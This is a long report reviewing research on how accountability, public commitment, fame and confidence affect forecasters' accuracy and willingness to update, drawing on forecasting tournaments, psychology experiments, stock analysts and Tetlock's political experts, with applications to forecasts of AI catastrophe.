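Process accountability was better for sharing knowledge. The outside raters could change their own forecasts after reading an explanation. They did so 10.6% of the time when the author was in the process group, 9.9% when the author was in the hybrid group and 8.2% when the author was in the outcome group. About 85% of these changes made the rater's forecast more accurate.

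The process group's explanations convinced more people to change their forecasts, but each change improved accuracy about as much as one prompted by the outcome group. Convincing more people benefits an organisation, because an analyst's insight is of little use to colleagues who don't understand or believe it. But Chang and colleagues warn that people may misjudge how much they learn from each other's explanations. Readers who found the process group's explanations more convincing would have been wrong to conclude that its members were better forecasters.

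Hybrid accountability did almost as well as the better alternative on both measures. The researchers tried only an equal weighting of accuracy and process, so it is unclear whether a different weighting would have done better.

### One result or a long record

The tournament's greater length seems the obvious reason why outcome accountability did well here after doing badly in the laboratory. On a single event, a forecaster who believes 70% and states 95% will often outscore one who states 70%, but over 137 independent events the chance of this is below one in a thousand. People who know they have many questions ahead can also risk trying a new method and drop it if it fails.

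Repetition cannot be the whole explanation, because participants in the phone experiment also got feedback on many predictions, and process accountability still did better on the simple version. But the rule behind the phones never changed, and people could find it through careful analysis, which expecting an interview encourages. The tournament questions had no such rule. The tournament forecasters had also already received good advice, so a demand for accuracy left them less helpless than the batter in Siegel-Jacobs and Yates's example.

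The groups also received different feedback. Members of the process group learned how their questions had turned out but did not receive their detailed Brier scores until the season ended. They could have calculated their scores themselves, but few people keep the necessary records without a reason to. Part of the outcome group's advantage may therefore come from regular information about their accuracy rather than from being held accountable for it. An employer could send people their accuracy scores without basing their evaluation on them, but the tournament had no such group.

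Governments rarely hold their forecasters to account over a long record. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, describe how critics blamed US intelligence agencies for missing the attacks of September 2001 and then for reporting weapons in Iraq that did not exist. They call this "accountability ping-pong". An agency that has just missed a threat warns more readily, raises a false alarm, and then becomes reluctant to warn again, so each adjustment trades one kind of error for the other. Tetlock and Mellers proposed scoring large numbers of forecasts instead, so that one conspicuous failure would count for less. The tournament resembles their proposal, although both practices hold people accountable for outcomes.

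### Too much conformity and too much deviation

In *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017) studied people learning to predict uncertain outcomes from several clues. Process accountability led participants to follow the prescribed rules too closely, and outcome accountability led them to stray too far from the rules.

Suppose a rule predicts correctly 75% of the time and nothing better is possible. A forecaster who takes every miss as a sign that something is wrong, and so predicts against the rule on a quarter of occasions chosen more or less at random, will be right only 62.5% of the time. Forecasters who worry about each result are prone to this error, which is called excessive deviation. Excessive conformity is following a rule after it has stopped working, for example because the world has changed and the rule is now right only 40% of the time. A forecaster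 who can defend herself by saying that she followed the rule has little reason to notice the change.

Two further studies by Patil and colleagues found that group norms that focused people on themselves reduced excessive conformity under process accountability, while norms that focused them on others reduced excessive deviation under outcome accountability. Which kind of accountability works better therefore depends on the group's norms, how good the rules are, and how much of the outcome is chance.

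Excessive conformity seems to have been the greater danger in the tournament. The guidelines were useful but incomplete, and they left too much to judgment for forecasters to have an exact formula to abandon. The process group might have won with a stricter and better formula. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one version of each system and that critics could blame the process group's result on vague guidelines or slow feedback.

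### Questions that take decades to resolve

The tournament forecasters answered to organisers who wanted accurate forecasts. They did not have to defend an unpopular probability to journalists, clients or colleagues, and most had little to lose if they scored badly. An expert who publishes a forecast answers to people who may care more about its message than its accuracy. The expert would still answer to those people if the forecasts were scored, and the tournament cannot show whether they or the scoring would have more influence.

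The tournament's questions also closed within months, so forecasters could learn from the results during the same season. Chang and colleagues think their findings apply best where chance plays a moderate part, as in forecasts one to two years ahead. When nobody can score a forecast in time, organisers can hold people accountable only for how they reached it.

Some of the benefits of process accountability should remain. Reviewers can still notice that an expert has ignored an obvious comparison, made an arithmetic error, or given a catastrophe a higher probability by 2050 than by 2100. Written reasons also help other experts see where they disagree. Hiding the expert's name and probability from raters, as the tournament did, makes it harder for them to reward reputation or agreement with their own views, although on a disputed question the argument itself will often reveal the author's side.

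But good process is hard to define without outcomes. The tournament's guidelines had already improved accuracy in earlier years, and the researchers chose which behaviours to reward by checking which had accompanied good Brier scores. Nobody can do this for forecasts of human extinction. Organisers would have to borrow rules that work for questions about missile tests, without being able to check that they still work. For instance, forecasters can easily follow the advice to start from a comparison class when the question is whether a leader will fall from power. For a catastrophe caused by AI, experts must first decide whether to compare AI with earlier technologies, with the arrival of a more capable species, or with nothing at all, and this choice may largely determine their answer.

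The same problem affects persuasion. Because the questions resolved, Chang and colleagues could tell that most changes of mind were improvements. On a question that never resolves, process accountability might make experts' explanations more convincing and bring their probabilities closer together, but nobody could tell whether the group had become more accurate. If raters shared a mistaken idea of good reasoning, the experts who adopted it would get the best marks.

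Organisers can restore some outcome accountability by also asking the same experts about related near-term events. Someone who gives a probability of AI catastrophe this century could also forecast next year's AI test results, accidents and laws, and receive a score for each. This would be a form of hybrid accountability, which did well in the tournament. A good record would show that the expert can turn evidence about AI into sensible probabilities over a year or so. It would be weaker evidence that their forecast for the century is sound, because two experts can agree about everything that will happen next year and still disagree about the risk of catastrophe this century.

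## Experiments on public commitment and later refusal to update

An expert who publishes a forecast will sooner or later see evidence against it. People in the accountability experiments defended positions they had already taken but received no new evidence, so we can't tell whether they would have changed their answers when they should have. Other researchers have asked people to commit to a judgment and then contradicted it.

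### Commitment against a wrong majority

In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), Deutsch and Gerard asked 101 students which of three lines was as long as a fourth. On 24 of the 36 trials, the other three people in the group all appeared to give the same, plainly wrong answer. In the face-to-face version, these people were working for the experimenters. In the anonymous version, the students sat behind partitions and pressed buttons, and the experimenters controlled the lights that supposedly showed the others' choices.

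Some students wrote down their own judgment on each trial before they saw anyone else's. One group used a toy writing pad and wiped it clean after every trial. Another wrote on unsigned sheets, which they knew nobody would collect. A third signed their sheets and knew that the experimenter would collect them. The table gives the average number of times, out of 24, that students made the same error as the majority:

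| Own judgment beforehand | Anonymous | Face to face |
|---|---|---|
| Not written down | 5.92 | 7.08 |
| Written on an erasable pad | 3.90 | Not tested |
| Written on an unsigned sheet | 1.37 | 1.67 |
| Written on a signed sheet and handed in | 1.38 | 2.52 |

Writing answers on paper cut these errors by about three quarters in the anonymous version, and writing them on an erasable pad cut them by less. Signing the paper brought no further reduction, and in the face-to-face version the students who signed made slightly more errors than those who did not. Deutsch and Gerard suspected that anything written in ink felt public to the students, whatever the instructions said. But the only audience for the signed sheets was an experimenter with no stake in the answers, so we can learn little from the experiment about signing a forecast that colleagues and journalists will read.

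A commitment to the group had the opposite effect. Deutsch and Gerard told another anonymous group, whose members wrote nothing down beforehand, that the groups with the fewest errors would win theatre tickets. Average errors still rose from 5.92 to 12.47. Seven of the 15 students mentioned feeling an obligation to the other members. Students also seem to have got into the habit of giving in. Those who began with the harder trials, in which the lines disappeared before anyone answered, made more errors over the whole experiment than those who began with the lines in view (5.71 against 4.12).

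Commitment improved accuracy here because the students' own judgments were nearly always right and the majority was wrong by design. If the majority had been right, commitment would have led students to keep their mistakes. Deutsch and Gerard distinguish *normative influence*, the pressure to meet other people's expectations, from *informational influence*, the acceptance of other people's judgments as evidence. Experts should resist normative influence and be open to informational influence, but writing a judgment down may make them resist both.

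### Commitment against good evidence

In *Preferences for Consistency*, Falk and Zimmermann (2011) tested how committing to an estimate affects people's use of valuable information. They showed 54 people a bowl containing 3,000 peas and paid up to €10 for an accurate estimate of the number. One group of 28 wrote down an estimate, which the experimenter recorded. The experimenter then told them that an earlier group's average estimate had been 2,615, that such averages are often close to the truth, and that they could revise their answers. The other 26 looked at the bowl for about as long and received the same information before giving any estimate.

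The earlier group's average was good advice, since only five of the 28 first estimates were closer to the truth. But people who had written down an estimate made little use of it. About 28% of their final answers were within 300 of the advised figure of 2,615, compared with 54% in the other group. Their final answers were on average 512 peas further from the truth than the other group's, an extra error of about 17%. The difference is statistically significant, but its size is very uncertain because there were so few people.

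The experiment does not show that the experimenter's knowledge of the first estimate mattered, because the people who wrote nothing down may never have settled on a number and so may have had less to give up. A later article, *Information Processing and Commitment* (Falk and Zimmermann, 2018), again found that writing down a first estimate made final beliefs less accurate, and attributes this to an internal desire to be consistent. That agrees with the line experiment, in which an unsigned sheet had as much effect as a signed one. An expert may therefore become attached to an estimate once she has written it down, even if no one else has seen it.

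Even a casual answer can have this effect. In another of the 2011 experiments, 32 people answered a questionnaire that included a hypothetical question about how much of €15 they would give to charity. Their average answer was €4.27. When they later received a real €15, about two thirds gave exactly what they had said, and the average gift was €5.38. People who had not seen the hypothetical question gave €7.63 on average. An expert who states a probability on a podcast because the host asked for one may likewise stick to it later.

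### Stock analysts after an earnings surprise

People in these experiments had no experience of the task and little to lose. Beshears and Milkman (2011), in *Do Sell-Side Stock Analysts Exhibit Escalation of Commitment?*, looked for the same behaviour among professionals who forecast company earnings for the clients of brokerage firms. Their data cover 6,202 analysts from 1990 to early 2008. They compared each analyst's forecasts of a company's annual earnings before and after it announced quarterly results, for a total of 130,499 pairs of forecasts.

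They illustrate the finding with two imaginary analysts. Most analysts, including B, expect a company to earn $1.00 per share in the first quarter, and B expects $4.00 for the year. A expects $1.10 and $4.40. The company earns only $0.90. Both have to lower their annual forecasts by the amount they missed in the first quarter, and the bad news should also make them less hopeful about the other three quarters. B lowers her forecast for those quarters by six cents, but A lowers hers by only one cent, although her first-quarter forecast was further off.

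The actual differences were smaller but in the same direction. An analyst whose quarterly forecast had been one standard deviation on the wrong side of the consensus responded about a third less to a given surprise than an analyst at the consensus. The standard deviation here measures the spread of forecasts for that company. The pattern held for both good and bad news, and both before and after regulators separated analysts from their firms' investment bankers in the early 2000s.

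An analyst who is slow to revise her forecast might be right to wait, because she might know something about the company that her colleagues do not. Beshears and Milkman tested this by calculating what the annual forecasts would have been without the extra stubbornness. The adjusted forecasts were more accurate on average. Analysts who had missed on the wrong side would have done best by responding slightly more to the news than those at the consensus.

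All of these analysts had issued forecasts to clients, so the study cannot compare them with analysts who kept their forecasts to themselves. Beshears and Milkman mention possible causes other than public commitment, such as analysts giving too much weight to their own research or staying too close to any earlier number. Their results show that professionals with frequent feedback and good pay still update too little after a bold mistake, but not how much of this comes from having an audience.

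### A model of bold newcomers and cautious veterans

Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, explain how someone could have good reasons not to act on new information. In their model, a manager repeatedly decides how much to invest in a project while others try to judge from those decisions how quickly the manager learns. The manager at first exaggerates new private information and eventually becomes unwilling to act on it.

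A simplified forecasting example shows why. Suppose several forecasters are estimating a country's long-run growth rate. They all start at 2%, and the true rate typically differs from that by one percentage point (one standard deviation). Every year each forecaster receives a private clue equal to the true rate plus a random error. The error is typically one point for an able forecaster and two points for a less able one. If they all report honestly, their forecasts will typically move by these amounts:

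| Clue | Able forecaster | Less able forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.71 points | 0.45 points |
| Second | 0.41 points | 0.37 points |
| Third | 0.29 points | 0.31 points |
| Fourth | 0.22 points | 0.27 points |

The able forecaster moves further at first because she should give her first clue more weight. With normally distributed errors, she should move half the way from 2% towards that clue, while the less able forecaster should move only a fifth of the way towards hers. By the third clue, the able forecaster has learned most of what she will learn, while the less able one is still correcting early mistakes. In general, if *v* is the variance of the error (1 or 4 here), the *n*th change has a variance of *v*/[(*v* + *n* − 1)(*v* + *n*)], which starts higher for the able forecaster and falls faster.

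Now suppose clients cannot see the clues and have to judge ability from the forecasts. A large first departure from 2% suggests ability, so a newcomer who wants to impress them has a reason to say 3.5% when she believes 3%. A large change in the fourth year suggests that her earlier information was poor, so she has a reason to say 3% when she has come to believe 2.5%. Clients who understand these incentives will discount both bold first forecasts and small later changes, but she still has a reason not to be honest, because an honest newcomer looks less able than she is if everyone else exaggerates.

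Prendergast and Stole derive their result only from observers learning about competence, so it holds even if clients don't pay extra for a spectacular success or punish failure harshly. But it depends on how the quality of information changes over time. If the able forecaster's third clue had a typical error of half a point instead of one, her forecast would typically move by 0.44 points, compared with 0.31 for the less able forecaster, and a large revision would again be a sign of ability. In a field where the best-informed people are suddenly learning much more than they used to, clients should be suspicious of a forecaster who never revises her forecast.

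### Error or strategy

In the model, stubbornness is a rational way to protect a reputation. This requires an audience that rewards consistency, and Falk and Zimmermann found that people did so in a laboratory experiment. They asked participants to estimate how often the letter *e* appeared in each of two texts, after telling them the number was the same in both. Other participants then chose one of two estimators for a similar task, seeing only how far apart each estimator's two answers were. Three quarters chose the more consistent estimator.

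The estimators expected consistency to be rewarded. When they could win €10 by being chosen, their two answers differed by 17 on average, compared with 54 in a group that nobody would be choosing from. Without the prize, people whose answers were closer together tended to be more accurate, so consistency was a reasonable sign of skill. With the prize, this relationship almost disappeared, because people without the skill could simply give similar answers twice. An audience that rewards experts for never changing their minds may therefore remove its own reason for trusting consistent experts. *Consistency as a Signal of Skills* (Falk and Zimmermann, 2017) also found that people value consistency and that others respond by acting more consistently.

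The evidence from analysts fits the strategic explanation less well. Beshears and Milkman compared analysts' stubbornness with their recognition in *Institutional Investor* magazine's awards, which are based on a survey of analysts' clients and are associated with higher pay. Analysts who more often stuck to a forecast after a miss on the wrong side were less likely to win recognition. The effect was modest. For a typical analyst without a previous award, a one-standard-deviation increase in stubbornness lowered the chance of recognition from 4.0% to 3.7%. Even stubbornness that turned out to be justified seemed to count against them. In IR Impact's *When sell-side analysts refuse to admit they're wrong* (2011), Milkman concludes, "We don't see any redeeming value for it".

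Experience also made no significant difference to this stubbornness, although the model predicts it should grow as a reputation becomes established. But years in the profession may be a poor measure of how long an analyst has been known for a particular view. Awards also don't capture everything analysts care about. Lee, Aleksanyan and colleagues interviewed analysts about abandoning failed recommendations and point out that clients, colleagues, sales teams and the media all see these failures. An analyst may dread admitting failure in front of them and put it off even if clients would forgive her. Halac and Kremer similarly describe how managers may delay ending a project when admitting failure would hurt their reputation.

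A forecaster can also misjudge her audience. If she stays silent because she believes clients despise a change of mind, when they actually dislike obstinacy more, her silence is strategic but mistaken. On balance, the analysts seem more mistaken than strategic. The pea experiment also suggests error, since participants were not paid to be consistent and lost money by it.

The difference matters to readers of published probabilities. A forecaster who publicly keeps her old number for strategic reasons might give her new one in a confidential interview, while a forecaster who is attached to her old number would repeat it. Concern for reputation can also move forecasters' stated probabilities closer to their colleagues', as models of herding describe, so it is not obvious in which direction a reader should correct a published probability.

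### Making revision cheaper

Falk and Zimmermann point out that changing one's mind is not a sign of weakness when everyone can see that circumstances have changed. Politicians therefore put much effort into explaining what is different now. A forecaster can avoid some of this effort by dating each probability and listing the main evidence behind it. A later reader can then see that "10%, March 2025" and "20%, November 2026" were based on different evidence, whereas without dates the second number would look like a retraction of the first.

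A forecaster can also announce beforehand how she will respond to particular events. Suppose she gives a catastrophe a 10% chance and says that a certain test result would be three times as likely if the catastrophe were coming as if it were not. The result would triple her odds from 1 to 9 to 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. If the result occurs, she has to move to 25% to be consistent with what she announced, so her desire to stand by an earlier statement favours the update. However, experts may disagree about whether the announced event has happened, and a forecaster who is reluctant to update has an incentive to argue that it hasn't.

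Frequent small updates make each change less conspicuous. They were normal in the forecasting tournament, but they can hide slow learning. If a forecaster goes from 10% to 12%, then 14%, then 16%, and expects to say 18% next month, she should say 18% now. Someone who uses all her evidence cannot predict the direction of her next revision, so a long series of small moves in one direction suggests that a forecaster is responding too slowly to what she knows.

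None of the studies above tested these remedies on experts. The closest evidence comes from the erasable pad, which helped the students resist the majority somewhat but left them less attached to their first judgment than ink did. This suggests that a committee could ask members for a rough private note before discussion, and for a number on the record only after they have seen the evidence.

### AI forecasters who changed their minds

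Some people who forecast AI progress have revised their views in public. In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said in "The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development" that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes human researchers in 2027. By the end of 2025 they had moved their own estimates later, a change that was easy to notice because the title included a date.

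These cases show that people with a large audience and a well-known position can still revise their views. They also suggest that revision is easier when the audience can see the evidence behind it. Patel gave AI's rapid progress in mathematics as a major reason for changing his mind, and his audience could see that progress too. He could present the revision as a response to news, with less need to admit an error. Both revisions also concerned when powerful AI will arrive. Someone who changes a probability of catastrophe seldom has such a clear event to point to, and may have built a career, an organisation or friendships around the old number.

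The cases cannot show what share of forecasters revise their forecasts, because people who keep their old ones rarely announce it. Twenty public changes of mind would suggest open-mindedness among 25 forecasters but might suggest the reverse among 500. To measure the share, a researcher would have to list the forecasters before the evidence arrived and then question all of them at fixed intervals, including those who had stopped commenting publicly.

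A public revision also does not show that the forecaster moved far enough. The stubborn analysts in Beshears and Milkman's data revised their forecasts too, and would have seemed responsive to anyone who checked only whether their numbers had changed. The researchers could detect the stubbornness only by comparing these analysts with colleagues who had received the same news, and checking both groups' forecasts against the earnings the company eventually reported.

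## Political experts in the media: fame, confidence and accuracy

Commentators on wars, elections and foreign governments seldom have their accuracy checked, whereas stock analysts learn every quarter how far off they were, and their clients can look it up. Political commentators often avoid numbers, and their audience has usually lost interest by the time anyone could judge the prediction. Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting political forecasts that he could score, and published the results in 2005. His results remain the main evidence on whether the experts people hear from most are also the best forecasters.

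### Tetlock's forecasters and their scores

Tetlock got the idea for his study in 1984, as the youngest member of a National Research Council committee on American-Soviet relations. According to *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019), he noticed that eminent experts flatly contradicted each other and that no counterargument changed their minds. He then recruited 284 experts, including economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists, who averaged more than 12 years' experience in their specialties (Gardner and Tetlock, *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, 2011).

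A typical question had three possible answers, such as a government losing strength, keeping its position or gaining strength at the next election. According to Collins's notes on *Expert Political Judgment*, the experts rated each answer from 0 to 10, with the three ratings adding up to 10. Gardner and Tetlock count about 28,000 predictions, while *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* gives 82,361 probability estimates, presumably because most predictions consisted of three probabilities.

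Gardner and Tetlock call the experts "anonymous volunteers", but Tetlock must have known who they were, since he compared their forecasts with their media prominence. In this report's terms, their answers were confidential rather than anonymous. The experts could not gain publicity from a bold forecast or be publicly embarrassed by a bad one.

Tetlock scored both calibration and *discrimination*, which is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. To score calibration, one groups the forecasts by stated probability, squares the gap between that probability and the share of events that happened, and averages the results over all forecasts. To score discrimination, one does the same with the gap between each group's share and the overall share. A low calibration score and a high discrimination score are good, and the Brier score for yes-or-no events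 is

Brier score = *b*(1 − *b*) + calibration − discrimination,

where *b* is the overall share of events that happened.

Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton, in an interview about the book, that when experts were 90% confident of something, it happened only about 70% of the time. Suppose an expert makes this mistake in both directions. She gives 50 events a 90% chance, and 35 of them happen. She gives another 50 events a 10% chance, and 15 of them happen. Her calibration score is 0.2² = 0.04. Her discrimination score is also 0.04, because 70% and 30% are both 20 points away from the overall 50%. The two cancel, leaving a Brier score of 0.25, the same as if she had said 50% every time. Saying 70% and 30% instead would have improved her score to 0.21, because she does know something about politics. A reader who knew she was overconfident could correct for it by moving her numbers towards 50%.

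Gardner and Tetlock report that the experts did only slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a simple rule that predicted more of the same. About 15% of the events the experts called impossible happened, and more than a quarter of those they called certain did not. LeCompte, reviewing the book, reports that specialists forecast about as well as professionals from other fields.

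Thinking style mattered more than credentials. Using names borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Tetlock distinguished *hedgehogs*, who apply one big idea to everything, from *foxes*, who combine several ideas and often qualify what they say. Foxes were more accurate and learned more from their mistakes. According to LeCompte, when a forecast failed, foxes changed their views by 59% of the amount prescribed by Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, compared with 19% for hedgehogs.

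### How strongly fame goes with overconfidence

LeCompte reports that experts who were more prominent in the media were more overconfident. In *Everybody's an Expert*, Menand quotes Tetlock as writing that experts in demand were "more overconfident than their colleagues who eked out existences far from the limelight".

Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* reports that more balanced thinkers, who tended to argue "on the one hand" and "on the other", were less overconfident (*r* = 0.37) and less in the limelight (*r* = 0.28). Both tendencies have many exceptions. If the traits follow a bell curve, the less balanced of two randomly chosen experts has about a 62% chance of being the more overconfident one and about a 59% chance of being the more prominent one.

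If balanced thinking were the only link between fame and overconfidence, the two would have a correlation of only about 0.10 (0.37 × 0.28), and the more famous of two experts would be the more overconfident one about 53% of the time. A viewer would learn much more about an expert's overconfidence from hearing how the expert argues than from knowing how often the expert appears on television.

Popular accounts sometimes overstate the result. According to one published by Marquette University Law School, fame is the only consistent predictor of accuracy, with more famous experts doing worse. That conflicts with Gardner and Tetlock's own account, in which style of thinking distinguished good forecasters from bad ones.

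In *The problem with punditry*, a newspaper column, Tetlock gives figures for ten-year forecasts that people with a dramatic message made between 1985 and 2005. Optimists gave an average probability of 65% to rosy scenarios, such as a Dow Jones index of 36,000, and 15% of these came true. Pessimists gave 70% to bleak scenarios, such as the break-up of Canada or Nigeria, and 12% came true. Tetlock adds that such people get lavish media attention and rarely face consequences for being wrong.

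### Three explanations for the correlation

One possible explanation is that the experts were overconfident before they became famous. The media may select overconfident people. Tetlock asked his Wharton interviewer to imagine a programme choosing between a guest who confidently expects a fundamentalist coup in Saudi Arabia and one who describes forces pulling in both directions and expects little to change. Overconfident experts may also try harder to get on television, which would produce the same correlation even if producers chose guests at random.

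Alternatively, fame may make experts overconfident. A commentator whom strangers treat as an authority may come to trust her own judgment too much, and every opinion she publishes gives her another position to defend. If so, her calibration should get worse after she becomes well known. The best test would use experts who become famous by accident. When a war breaks out in a country that had received little attention, the few specialists on it suddenly appear on television often, whatever their personalities. A researcher who had already been scoring specialists on many countries could check whether these specialists became more overconfident than the rest.

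The third possibility is that public experts overstate what they believe. Van Zant (2021) notes that advisers have to consider what people want to hear and how to simplify their advice, so what they say can differ from their private judgments. A researcher could test this by asking experts for a confidential probability in the same week they discuss the event on air. If their public statements were consistently more extreme, the experts would be exaggerating at least some of their confidence.

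A correlation between fame and overconfidence fits all three explanations, but Tetlock's study was confidential, which counts against the third as a complete account. The famous experts had no viewers to impress when they answered his questions, yet they were more overconfident than their colleagues. They may have exaggerated even more on television, which the study could not detect. Some experts did use showmanship as a defence. LeCompte describes their argument that accuracy is not what hedgehogs are after in public, because they are playing to journalists who want "glib sound bites". But experts with this motive were neither more hedgehog-like nor less accurate than others.

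Choosing between the first two explanations is harder. Tetlock writes that causality "surely flows in both directions", but his two examples, that overconfident experts are more quotable and that they seek more attention, both describe how overconfidence leads to fame. Nobody scored the same experts before and after they became famous. Experts who have exaggerated in public for years may also have come to believe their exaggerations, so their answers in a confidential interview would no longer differ from what they say in public.

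### How listeners respond to confidence

Experiments can at least show whether confidence helps advisers sell their advice. In Radzevick and Moore's *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (2011), participants tried to sell advice to others. The advisers were overconfident, which helped them sell it, and competing with other advisers made them more overconfident.

*Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, a press report on Don Moore's work reposted by Crossing Wall Street, describes an experiment in which people guessed strangers' weights and could buy advice. Before buying, they saw how confident each adviser was but not which weight the adviser had chosen. More confident advisers found more buyers, and advisers gave increasingly precise answers over the rounds. This trend disappeared when each guesser could only accept or refuse a single adviser. Guessers tended to avoid advisers who had been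 wrong before, but confidence mattered more to them.

This supports the third explanation more directly than anything in Tetlock's data, because the same kind of people expressed more confidence when they had rivals. (Forecasters who compete for a prize can have a similar incentive to be bold.) But the setup favoured confidence, because the buyers had little other information to judge by.

Listeners judge confident advisers more harshly after learning that they were wrong. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues had people read testimony from two witnesses to a car accident. According to the British Psychological Society, readers at first found the confident witness more credible, but favoured the unconfident one after learning that both had been wrong about something they had done earlier that day. Tenney and colleagues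 concluded that people judge whether a speaker's confidence is justified, and assume it is until they learn otherwise.

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested how an adviser's confidence and accuracy affect credibility. They asked 184 people, mostly students, to estimate weights from photographs of faces, using advice that could help them win money. A fictional adviser, who had supposedly seen the whole body, gave a ten-pound range and a level of confidence, which averaged 95% for confident advisers and 30% for unconfident ones. Over five photographs, the adviser was either always right or always wrong, and participants learned the true weight each time. On a five-point scale of credibility, confident advisers scored higher than unconfident ones if they were accurate (4.00 against 3.67), but lower if they were inaccurate (2.23 against 2.84).

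A second experiment, with 377 people, varied whether participants could find out how accurate the adviser was. The table shows how far they moved from their own first estimate towards the adviser's, where 0 means not at all and 1 means all the way:

| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Available for a fee | 0.77 | 0.54 |
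| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |

When feedback was free, the difference between confident and unconfident advisers could easily be due to chance, and accuracy mattered much more. Without feedback, people moved almost all the way to the confident adviser's estimate, whether it was right or wrong.

The results for paid feedback are the most relevant to punditry. Checking the adviser on one photograph cost one lottery ticket, and the most anyone could win per photograph was two, so it may have been sensible not to check. But 53% of people with an unconfident adviser checked at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one. Confidence therefore made advisers more persuasive and made people less likely to find out when their adviser was wrong. Checking a pundit is much harder, because a viewer must search through years of broadcasts for predictions that often lack a date or a number.

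Listeners can accept uncertainty in advice. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies with 4,806 participants. People preferred confident advisers to those who said they were "not sure", but they did not mind advice that gave a range, a numerical probability, or a statement that one event was "more likely" than another. They did dislike it when advisers who seemed confident added "probably", according to Chicago Booth's summary of the studies. In most of the studies in Gaertig and Simmons (2023), people were more likely to choose an adviser's forecast over their own when it came with a confidence interval, although not every difference was statistically significant.

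An expert can therefore sound sure of her analysis while giving an event a 30% chance.

It is not clear why Moore's buyers nevertheless rewarded excessive precision. Rude (2023) suggested in a talk that the reason may be the kind of uncertainty people think they face. A wide range for a person's weight may look like ignorance, because a better judge would know the weight. But a range may look sensible for uncertain events like those the participants in Gaertig and Simmons's studies were forecasting. If that is right, political experts should lose little by giving probabilities. However, none of these experiments tested the producers who choose which experts viewers hear, and who might seldom invite foxes even if audiences would be happy with them.

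### When a correct prediction is a bad sign

People who look at an expert's record may remember one spectacular success and little else. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), Denrell and Fang showed that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. They derived this from a model of forecasting and found the same pattern in two laboratory experiments and in economic forecasts published by the *Wall Street Journal*.

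Suppose a market crashes in one year out of 20, and 100 forecasters announce each year whether they expect a crash. Eighty of them are careful. They predict 10% of the crashes and raise a false alarm in 1% of the other years. The other 20 are alarmists who overreact to every scare. They predict 60% of the crashes but raise a false alarm in 30% of the other years. On average, 8 careful forecasters and 12 alarmists will have predicted any given crash. If everyone who predicted it becomes famous, three fifths of the newly famous forecasters will be alarmists, even though alarmists are only a fifth of the profession.

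If one of these celebrities then predicts another crash, how seriously the audience should take the warning depends on whether the celebrity is a careful forecaster or an alarmist. The chance of a crash is about 34% after a careful forecaster's warning, but only about 10%, or twice the base rate, after an alarmist's.

*"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (Denrell, 2013) describes Denrell and Fang's analysis of three years of quarterly interest rate and inflation forecasts published in the *Journal*. The analyst with the most accurate extreme forecasts had the worst overall record, while those who stayed closest to conventional wisdom were the most accurate.

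This seems to contradict Prendergast and Stole's model, in which a bold first forecast is a sign of ability. But everyone in their model knows how much weight their own information deserves, so the boldest forecasters have the best information. Denrell and Fang allow for people who overreact to their information. A bold forecast that comes true may then come from good information or from overreaction, and for rare events overreaction can easily be the more common cause. Several correct warnings with few false alarms would be much better evidence of skill.

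The argument also doesn't justify ignoring alarmists. In the example, they predict six times as large a share of the crashes as careful forecasters do, so someone who would be ruined by a crash may want to hear every warning. That person should still treat each warning as a 10% chance of a crash, however sure the alarmist sounds.

### Track records that listeners could use

Tetlock proposes scoring pundits' predictions. He argues in his column that if people could see how much accuracy they were giving up for entertainment or party loyalty, they might choose to read more accurate pundits, and pundits might then become humbler. Gardner and Tetlock also propose that the two sides in a policy debate say in advance what results they expect and what would make them admit they were wrong. They acknowledge that it would be very hard to find a referee both sides trust.

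Well-known experts have little reason to enter forecasting tournaments. Tetlock and Gardner point out in *How to see the future and know it when you see it* that everyone expects a famous pundit to beat ordinary people, so the pundit can at best meet that expectation and has a good chance of falling short.

When questions resolve quickly, even a fairly short record can be useful. Suppose one expert's 90% forecasts come true 90% of the time and another's only 70%. Over ten independent forecasts, the first expert will be wrong once on average and the second three times. The well-calibrated expert has only a 7% chance of being wrong three or more times, and the overconfident one has a 15% chance of being wrong at most once. Ten forecasts would sometimes mislead an audience, but they would be a far better guide than an expert's manner on television.

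Forecasts of catastrophe provide no such record, because ten years without a catastrophe do little to show whether an expert who said 1% was more accurate than one who said 10%. Someone choosing between the two experts is in much the same position as Sah and colleagues' participants without feedback, who relied on the adviser's confidence.

When a forecast can't yet be checked, the nearest substitute is the forecaster's record on other questions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks, including AI, that included both subject experts and "superforecasters", people who had forecast accurately over short periods. Tetlock's data give some reason to take such records seriously. According to LeCompte, people who did better on short-term forecasts also did better on long-term ones and on subjects outside their own field. But even the ten-year forecasts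 in Tetlock's study concerned stock markets, governments and the survival of states, whose outcomes he could wait to check.

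## Economists who sign their forecasts and economists who do not

Economic forecasters give numbers, and official statistics usually show within a year or so how close they came. Some surveys print the forecasters' names and others do not, so economics should be a good field for testing whether people forecast differently when they have to sign. For decades the magazine *Business Week* ended each year with named economists' forecasts for the next one. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's Survey of Professional Forecasters asks similar questions every quarter but publishes the answers under code numbers instead of names.

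The economist Dean Croushore wrote in 1993 that hiding forecasters' names was "designed to encourage people to provide their best forecasts" (quoted in Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen, *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, 2013). He thought anonymous economists would feel freer to take an extreme position they believed in. He also reported a worry that forecasters may take less care when they can get neither credit nor blame.

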